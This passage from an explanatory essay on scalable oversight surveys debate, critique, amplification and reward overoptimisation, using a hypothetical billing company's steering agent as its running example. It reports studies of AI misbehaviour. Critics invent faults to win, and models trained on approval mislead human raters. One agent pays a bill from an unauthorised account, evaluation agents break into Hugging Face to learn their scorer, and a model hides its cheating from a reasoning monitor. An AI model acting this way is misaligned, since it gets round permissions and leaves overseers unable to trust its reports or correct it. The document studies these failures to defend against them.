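3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She then splits that subclaim, and the process repeats.
4. A person judges the small claim at the end. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named the right direction, and loses if she named the wrong one.

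Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. So she gains nothing by hiding a flaw so well that she can't find it either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find good enough probabilities with computing power comparable to Alice's, but only if each step has few subclaims. The computation he needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about 4,000 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

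An honest Alice also needs an argument whose subclaims she can all answer and whose conclusion isn't too sensitive to errors in any of them. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a small number. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do has ρ = 4. An earlier version of the paper defined this condition in a way that made its main theorem wrong, which the July 2026 version corrects.

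The billing company's most important claim, that no path through the code charges a customer twice, fits this condition badly because one double-charging path would make it false. If an argument depends on all q of its subclaims, ρ equals q, and the protocol loses its advantage over checking everything. The guaranteed average reward for honesty also shrinks quickly, as 1/ρ^(d+1) for d rounds of splitting. With ρ = 4 and five rounds it is 1/4,096, which training could easily miss among noisier rewards. Alice can do better with overlapping evidence, such as many tests, none of them essential on its own.

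If Alice can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but requiring a stable argument could rule out much useful work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) identifies the same restriction and proposes another protocol.

### Did the judges lack ability or information?

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read and quote from the story, which the judges couldn't read, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. In a comparison called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

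| Judge | Without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, while making a lone consultant more persuasive lowered it. This supports the hope that arguing for the truth is easier when an opponent is present.

But Khan and colleagues describe the judges, who couldn't read the story, as otherwise as capable as the debaters, so the debate may have helped mainly by finding the right passages. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage weakens when judges can see the passage. It also reports that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains when weaker models judged stronger ones in mathematics, coding and logic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI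 Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the same 2024 study, when the debaters had no extra information, judges who used debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered directly.

A steering agent can usually open every file in the project but has trouble following the code, so the later experiments are closer to its situation. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that a weak judge may reason too poorly to follow any debate.

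### One good critique may be enough

Elasky and colleagues let judges see the whole problem and the proposed answer. A strong model proposed a solution and defended it, and the same model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the model defended its answer without a critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

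| Strong model and judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Visual logic puzzles | 13% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Visual logic puzzles | 29% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65% | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
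| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

A judge that solved only one puzzle in eight could still benefit from a critic. The successful pairs were those in which the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking once it had a critic. The share of its correct verdicts in which it had worked through the problem fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs.

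Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement rather than later rebuttals, so the company could save the cost of a full debate when it needs only a single verdict.

In each of the three successful pairs, the judge scored within three points of the critic, so the company could have got about equally good labels from the critic alone. A judge would be more useful if it could catch a critic that was trying to mislead it, but these critics had no reason to mislead.

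#### How many false faults do critics add?

A critic can give a weak judge a specific failure to test, such as a sequence of payments that charges someone twice. Elasky and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2024 work on CriticGPT, a model that critiques model-written code, as evidence that such criticism helps people find flaws. However, critics sometimes report problems that don't exist.

In their own experiment, the problems that critics invented did little harm. In the successful pairs, judges with a critic approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers than judges without one, and rejected right answers about as often. Most of the critics' mistakes were failures to object to a wrong answer.

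Critics behave differently when rewarded for winning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, rewarded a critic for persuading a judge that a solution was wrong. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when its instructions told it to. With a weakened judge, it regularly invented faults. So a low rate of false faults in an ordinary model is weak evidence that the rate will stay low after the model is trained to win arguments.

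A critic also has to improve as the coding system improves. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models became better critics but also produced answers that were harder to criticise. If the critic finds no flaws, that is evidence that the code is sound only to the extent that the critic usually finds the flaws that exist.

### What debate does for human judges

Carro and colleagues recruited people to judge debates about technologies they were unlikely to know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The study included many people whose general belief about the topic was wrong.

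Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but didn't change significantly after consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). The 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, and part of the gain could have come from people losing faith in their first answer and then guessing. That alone would have raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50%. The consultancy group started slightly above 50%, so it couldn't have gained this way. When groups took a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

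Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may be due to chance. In panels of similar models, judges that were in the minority with the right answer gave it up more often than judges with the wrong answer corrected it. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

*SLMJury* (2026) tested another kind of debate, in which the judges themselves discuss an answer. None of these discussions did better than the strongest judge in the group did alone.

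The way a debater argues can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges explained their verdicts in 196 debates where one debater's argument played on a bias, and they sided with that debater 62% of the time. Judges seemed to do better when they relied on physical evidence in the debate, although the sample for this was small. A steering agent might similarly give more weight to a failed test than to a well-written objection.

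### Training with debate

Most of these experiments test whether a debate helps the judge with a single verdict. Kenton and colleagues instead tested debate as a training method, which was its original purpose. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the model earned a reward when the judge accepted its solution. In debate, the same model also learned to play a critic, which earned the share of the reward that the solver didn't. Neither method used the correct answers in training.

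| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The two-point gain closes 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak under debate, while in the baseline it fell even as the judge's approval kept rising. A company without correct answers couldn't tell when to stop training the baseline, so debate is more useful than the two-point gain alone would indicate.

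When the researchers weakened the judge, letting the solver reply to the critic nearly made up for the judge's weakness. When they instructed the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction. This was a mild test, because an instruction is much easier to override than a goal the model has learned.

The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate, whether or not it was right. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also keeps a critic from explaining a subtle fault. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to manipulate the judge unless the rules restrain them. They say Wells and colleagues saw this in a similar experiment, also from 2026, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

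The capability gap in this experiment was small. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself, and the trained model solved 75%. Math problems also have definite answers, unlike the question of whether a billing design is wise.

### Splitting the task among copies

Debate trains models to win, so safety arguments about pure imitators don't cover it. Iterated amplification, from Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, is the main proposal for making imitation itself scale. In its simplest form it works like this:

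1. A model learns to imitate a person answering easy questions.
2. The person takes a harder question, splits it into smaller ones, gives these to copies of the model, and combines their answers.
3. A new model learns to give the combined answer directly.
4. The person repeats the process with copies of the new model and harder questions.

To decide whether the billing system can charge a customer twice, the person might ask which parts of the code can start a payment, what happens if each part is interrupted, and whether two can run at once. If every question splits into five, an answer after ten rounds depends on 5^10, or nearly ten million, small answers. Nobody has to work through them all, because each new model has learned to answer directly the questions that the previous round had to split.

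In each round the imitator learns to copy a person working with many helpers, who should demonstrate the task better than the person could alone. This would raise the limit on what a model can learn by imitation, without any outside reward. Each model learns from the combined work of weaker ones, unlike in a chain of supervisors, where each system checks a slightly stronger one.

The method assumes that people can split hard questions into parts they can handle and recombine the answers. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this idea as "factored cognition". The assumption is plausible for a survey of the payment code, but less so for a design that depends on a concept nobody in the process has. Byrnes's doubts about whether imitators can learn a new field therefore apply here too. The 2018 experiments used algorithmic tasks, which are much easier to divide than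 most of the company's questions.

Mistakes can also build up. Suppose each model makes a fresh mistake on 0.1% of questions, every question splits into five, and an answer is wrong if any part of it is. If all mistakes are independent, then

| Model | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| First | 0.1% |
| Second | 0.6% |
| Third | 3.1% |
| Fourth | 14% |
| Fifth | 54% |

If three copies answered each subquestion independently and the majority decided, the error rate would stay at about 0.1% in every round. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which voting can't correct. The person would need some other way to notice a bad answer, such as asking the same question in a different way and comparing the answers.

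That check works poorly when the flaw is hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano expect obfuscated arguments to limit amplification as well as debate, because a person who combines many answers may be unable to tell which one is slightly wrong.

### Learning the background knowledge first

People sometimes can't answer a question because they lack knowledge that a model picked up from its data. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* describes a simplified form of Christiano's idea for giving them that knowledge in writing.

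Its example is a set of dog photographs in which every husky is standing on snow. A network could learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", and would then fail on huskies standing on grass. Imitative generalisation searches for written instructions z that make this sum as large as possible:

log (how plausible people find z) + Σ log (probability people give to the known label, if they assume z)

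Models learn to imitate both kinds of human judgement, so that the search can try many instructions. People then use the best instructions to label some of the new photographs, and another model learns from their labels.

"A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with white at the bottom" explain the known labels equally well. If people find the second 1,000 times less plausible, it scores 6.9 nats lower. A strange but true instruction can make up the same difference if it fits the data better. If it gives each known label twice the probability that its rival does, ten cases are enough, since 2^10 is 1,024.

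For the billing company, z might be a handbook on how payments fail, chosen because it accounts for past failures and makes sense to engineers. The steering agent would apply the handbook to new designs. This addresses the problem of a student that learns to say what its supervisor would have said, because the supervisor giving the answers now has the missing knowledge.

The page describes the method as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching over long texts is hard, and people may be unable to read a text containing everything a large model knows, so they might need debate or amplification to use it. Some knowledge may not fit into words at all, so the text z could be replaced by a neural network with notes on what its parts do. People would then have to judge whether the notes are true. A handbook that sounds right and fits the known failures could also be wrong about a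 new kind of failure.

### What the steering agent still has to get right

| Method | What the judge must be able to do | Where a weak judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Settle the last small claim without being swayed on the way | Objections that persuade without being true |
| Critique | Check a reported fault | Faults that it can't reproduce, and faults the critic missed |
| Amplification | Split questions well and combine the answers | Work that needs a concept none of the helpers has |
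| Imitative generalisation | Say what a text implies and whether it is plausible | Knowledge too long or too strange to assess |

Of these methods, critique requires the least from the agent when the critic supplies something the agent can run. Amplification and imitative generalisation require the most, because they rely on human judgement, or an imitation of it, to organise the work or assess whole bodies of knowledge. Debate falls in between, and how much it requires depends on whether the dispute narrows to something the agent can check.

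Before it pays for a critic, the billing company can run a test that follows from Elasky and colleagues' results. Using modules with planted flaws, it can compare the verdicts of the agent alone, the critic alone, and the agent with the critic's report. If the critic alone is no better than the agent alone, its reports probably won't help. The company should also give the agent some false reports about sound modules, because an agent that accepts those is only passing on the critic's opinion.

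## What happens when a system is optimised against its supervisor?

When Kenton and colleagues trained a model only on a judge's verdicts, the model's accuracy eventually fell while the judge's approval kept rising. Training had led the model to produce more solutions of the kind the judge wrongly accepted, though the judge had not become worse at reading solutions.

A steering agent's accuracy on ordinary work is a poor guide to its accuracy once another system is trained on its verdicts. Suppose the agent scores 999 of every 1,000 modules sensibly but gives the remaining one, which is flawed, a higher score than any sound module gets. If the company accepts the first version the coding system writes, it gets a flawed module 0.1% of the time. If the coding system writes 1,000 versions and the company keeps the highest-scoring one, the company gets a flawed module 63% of the time, because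 that is the chance that at least one version has the flaw.

Best-of-n selection picks the highest-scoring of n attempts. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, since it makes high-scoring behaviour more likely on the next attempt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calls this amplification and points out that the optimiser doesn't need to represent the judge's weakness. Keeping high-scoring outputs is enough, so a system with no aims of its own can end up exploiting its supervisor.

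### How far can optimisation go before quality falls?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the larger model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the true reward.

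The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the judge's score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves are

best-of-n selection: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

The starting model has a reward of zero. A larger α means faster improvement, and a larger β means that the judge's errors take over sooner. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero:

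- For best-of-n selection, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/2β.
- For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n selection peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats. The divergence for n attempts is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the company should stop at about 147 attempts. At d = 4 the gain is gone, and the chosen answers are no better than ones picked at random. In reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times its own peak distance.

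Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 attempts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

A bigger judge allows more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every judge, while β fell as the judge grew, so the peak came later and was higher. Small changes in β have a large effect because it appears in an exponent. If α = 1, lowering β from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises its height by a quarter. More training data for the judge also helped, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

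The size of the optimised model mattered much less. Gao and colleagues optimised models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same judge. The true reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for both, and the judge overrated both by about the same amount. This is somewhat encouraging for weak supervisors, since a stronger model might have exploited the judge faster. But the evidence comes from two sizes of a GPT-3-era model. Gao and colleagues say that these models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

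#### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random errors alone wouldn't make true quality fall. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise each follow a bell curve. Selecting for high scores then selects partly for luck, but expected quality still rises with the score. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, expected quality rises half as fast as the score.

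Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from outputs unlike those in the judge's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in that data, so the judge keeps rewarding length after the extra text has stopped helping. This is distribution shift again, but here training pushes the system towards situations where the judge is wrong.

### What later experiments add

Leaving out the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, and found the same curve as in reinforcement learning, with the same formula fitting the results well.

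*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rise and fall with a newer kind of judge, a language model given a written list of criteria. The team trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked answers to a separate set of questions. The score Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. When the team trained on science questions instead, Sonnet's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

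The stronger judge can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in one judge could explain a constant gap between the two scores, but not one score falling while the other rises. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed. They trained with the cheaper judge because the stronger one costs 20 times as much. A company would face the same choice between its steering agent and its experts.

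How much optimisation a judge can support also depends on how much it has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

gain in true quality ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons the judge learned from, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, this ceiling stops rising, and further optimisation risks exploiting the judge's errors. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats to the useful budget.

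In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true quality of each answer, and the judges had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gain grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the amount of data. As M rose 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √log M grew by about 40%. The team only selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written, so the result still needs testing on models trained against the judge. It also needs testing with human preferences.

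### Models trained for human approval

People can be overrated as judges too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on stand-ins for human approval, then asked people to check the models' work. In one task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run their own tests.

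For the story questions, the reward came from a model trained either on general chatbot preferences or on people's judgements of such arguments. For programs, it came from passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
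| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed, but their wrong arguments became more coherent and their wrong programs became harder to read. Raters checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so they weren't getting lazy. A detector that had worked almost perfectly on a deliberately corrupted model was little better than chance on these models.

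#### A dispute over the set-up

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) examines the code and concludes that mistakes in the set-up may explain much of the effect. The program truncated the stories so severely that in about 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all. Neither model could learn to favour the truth, so training could reward only persuasive arguments. The program also truncated roughly a third of the programming problems.

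Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences. They gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, it learned almost nothing, though its accuracy didn't fall. They didn't repeat the study with human raters or rerun the other two versions. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

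The criticism is convincing, and the numbers in the table are a poor estimate of what ordinary training does. But the case most relevant to a weak supervisor lies between the two experiments. The coding system can tell whether its design works and the steering agent can't, which is like giving the full story to the model but not to the judge. Chandna and colleagues gave the story to both or to neither, so they didn't test this case. A judge that can't recognise the truth gives a system no incentive to report it, even if the system has the full story.

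### Feedback can have the same effect without training

Suppose the steering agent rejects 95% of unsound designs, and the coding system can revise and resubmit without limit. If the agent's mistakes on the revisions are independent, an unsound design has a 64% chance of being accepted within 20 submissions. The repeated attempts are a form of best-of-n selection, which doesn't require training the coding system on the agent's verdicts.

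A capable system can use each rejection to choose its next attempt, so it does better than it would by resubmitting at random. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, calls the resulting failure in-context reward hacking, because the model's weights stay the same and only the text it sees changes. In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote Twitter posts on 100 news topics. In each round it tried to write a more engaging post than the best one so far, and GPT-3.5 judged whether it had succeeded. Over about ten rounds, the posts became both more engaging and more toxic.

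In another experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents carried out tasks with simulated tools that sometimes returned errors. The agents found ways around the errors and completed more tasks, but they also broke more serious constraints. One agent couldn't pay a bill from the chosen account, so it paid from another without permission.

Larger models and clearer instructions did not solve the problem. Within the Claude 3 family, the larger models' posts became more toxic than the smaller ones'. Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxicity reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. These models are old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but Pan reports that feedback loops have since caused problems in products, including Grok and Codex.

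The billing company should therefore test its steering agent over many rounds with the coding system, as Pan recommends for agents in general. Checking single verdicts would miss the effect. The company could also limit resubmissions and send a design to a person after, say, the third rejection.

A system may also try to find out how it is scored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

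### Reading the system's reasoning

A supervisor that can't judge finished code may still learn something from how the system arrived at it. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a weaker model can read it. The code may look fine even when the system has written in its reasoning that it couldn't solve the problem and would write something to satisfy the tests instead.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI's Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. GPT-4o detected far more of the cheating when it could read the stronger model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. The team then made GPT-4o's verdicts part of the stronger model's reward. Under heavy optimisation, the stronger model kept cheating but stopped revealing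 it in its reasoning.

This is why developers try to keep graders from seeing the reasoning during training. Training then doesn't directly reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent. But the company also can't use the reasoning to correct the system, however alarming it is, and has to respond in some other way, such as stopping the run. Developers can also easily expose the reasoning to graders by accident. The OpenAI study that Redwood Research reviewed, mentioned in the first section, investigated training in which this had happened.

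Even reasoning that nobody has graded can be incomplete. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) gave models hints that changed their answers, and the models usually didn't mention using them. So the lack of an admission in the reasoning is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, although an admission is strong evidence of a problem.

How much a supervisor can learn from a model's reasoning also varies between models. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable. An upgrade to the coding system can therefore leave the agent able to see less of its reasoning, while also widening the capability gap. Before relying on a new version's reasoning, the company could give it tasks with a tempting shortcut and check how often the reasoning reveals the shortcut when the model takes it.

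### What slows the decline

Stopping early is the simplest remedy, but the company has to know when to stop. A KL penalty, which discourages the model from diverging from its starting point, doesn't show when that is. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and gave no better true reward at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. To find where true reward peaks, the company needs a measure of quality that isn't part of the training reward.

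The company's experts could provide one by checking a sample of modules at intervals. If about 85% of modules are sound and each sample contains 200 different ones, chance can produce differences of up to about seven percentage points between samples. The experts would notice a collapse like the one in the science run but could easily miss a drop of three points. Stopping somewhat late isn't disastrous, at least by Gao and colleagues' curves. Going 50% past the distance at which the gain peaks loses about a quarter of that gain in best-of-n selection and a tenth in reinforcement learning.

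#### Changing the judge

The company can also retrain the agent on fresh labels for the coding system's latest work. If it does this k times at equal distances during reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues estimate that the true reward goes up by

βd log k

This assumes that α and β stay constant, and it can hold only up to some number of rounds. Because of the logarithm, going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise says that retraining slows the decline but brings smaller gains each time. The fresh labels must come from someone who can see the agent's mistakes.

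Using several judges reduces only some errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the true quality plus a bias plus noise. Averaging the scores of ten judges removes most of the noise but leaves any bias they share, and models often share their mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper which, according to its title, found that groups of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

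*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that when judges score different qualities, the way their scores are combined can also cause failure. For example, if the company adds a speed score to a safety score, a coding system can raise its total by gaining three points on speed and losing two on safety, even if both scores are accurate.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues removed a random subset of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion always earned a reward. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B, with the late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

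| Criteria used in training | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About half, redrawn at each step | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Varying the criteria softened the decline but didn't prevent it. On the science questions, using all the criteria and stopping at the peak would have given a result ten points better than varying them and continuing to train. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty criteria before training starts, which can be combined with methods like this one.

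#### Training a system to write work that others can check

The remedies described so far are meant to make the judge harder to exploit. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues instead tried to make the work easier to judge. A strong model, the prover, solves school mathematics problems, and a much weaker one, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. In some rounds the prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in others for incorrect solutions that convince it. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the game repeats.

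The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds. People with limited time also became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although none of them took part in the training. By contrast, a model trained only to get the right answer wrote solutions that people found harder to check.

The accuracy of the model trained to be checkable improved only about half as much as that of the model trained for correct answers alone. The method also needs known correct answers during training, which are available for school mathematics but mostly not for billing designs. The company could train the coding system on problems with known answers and hope that it still writes checkable work on other problems. It might reasonably accept lower performance in the payment code, where a missed fault is expensive, but not in the code that lays out the invoices.
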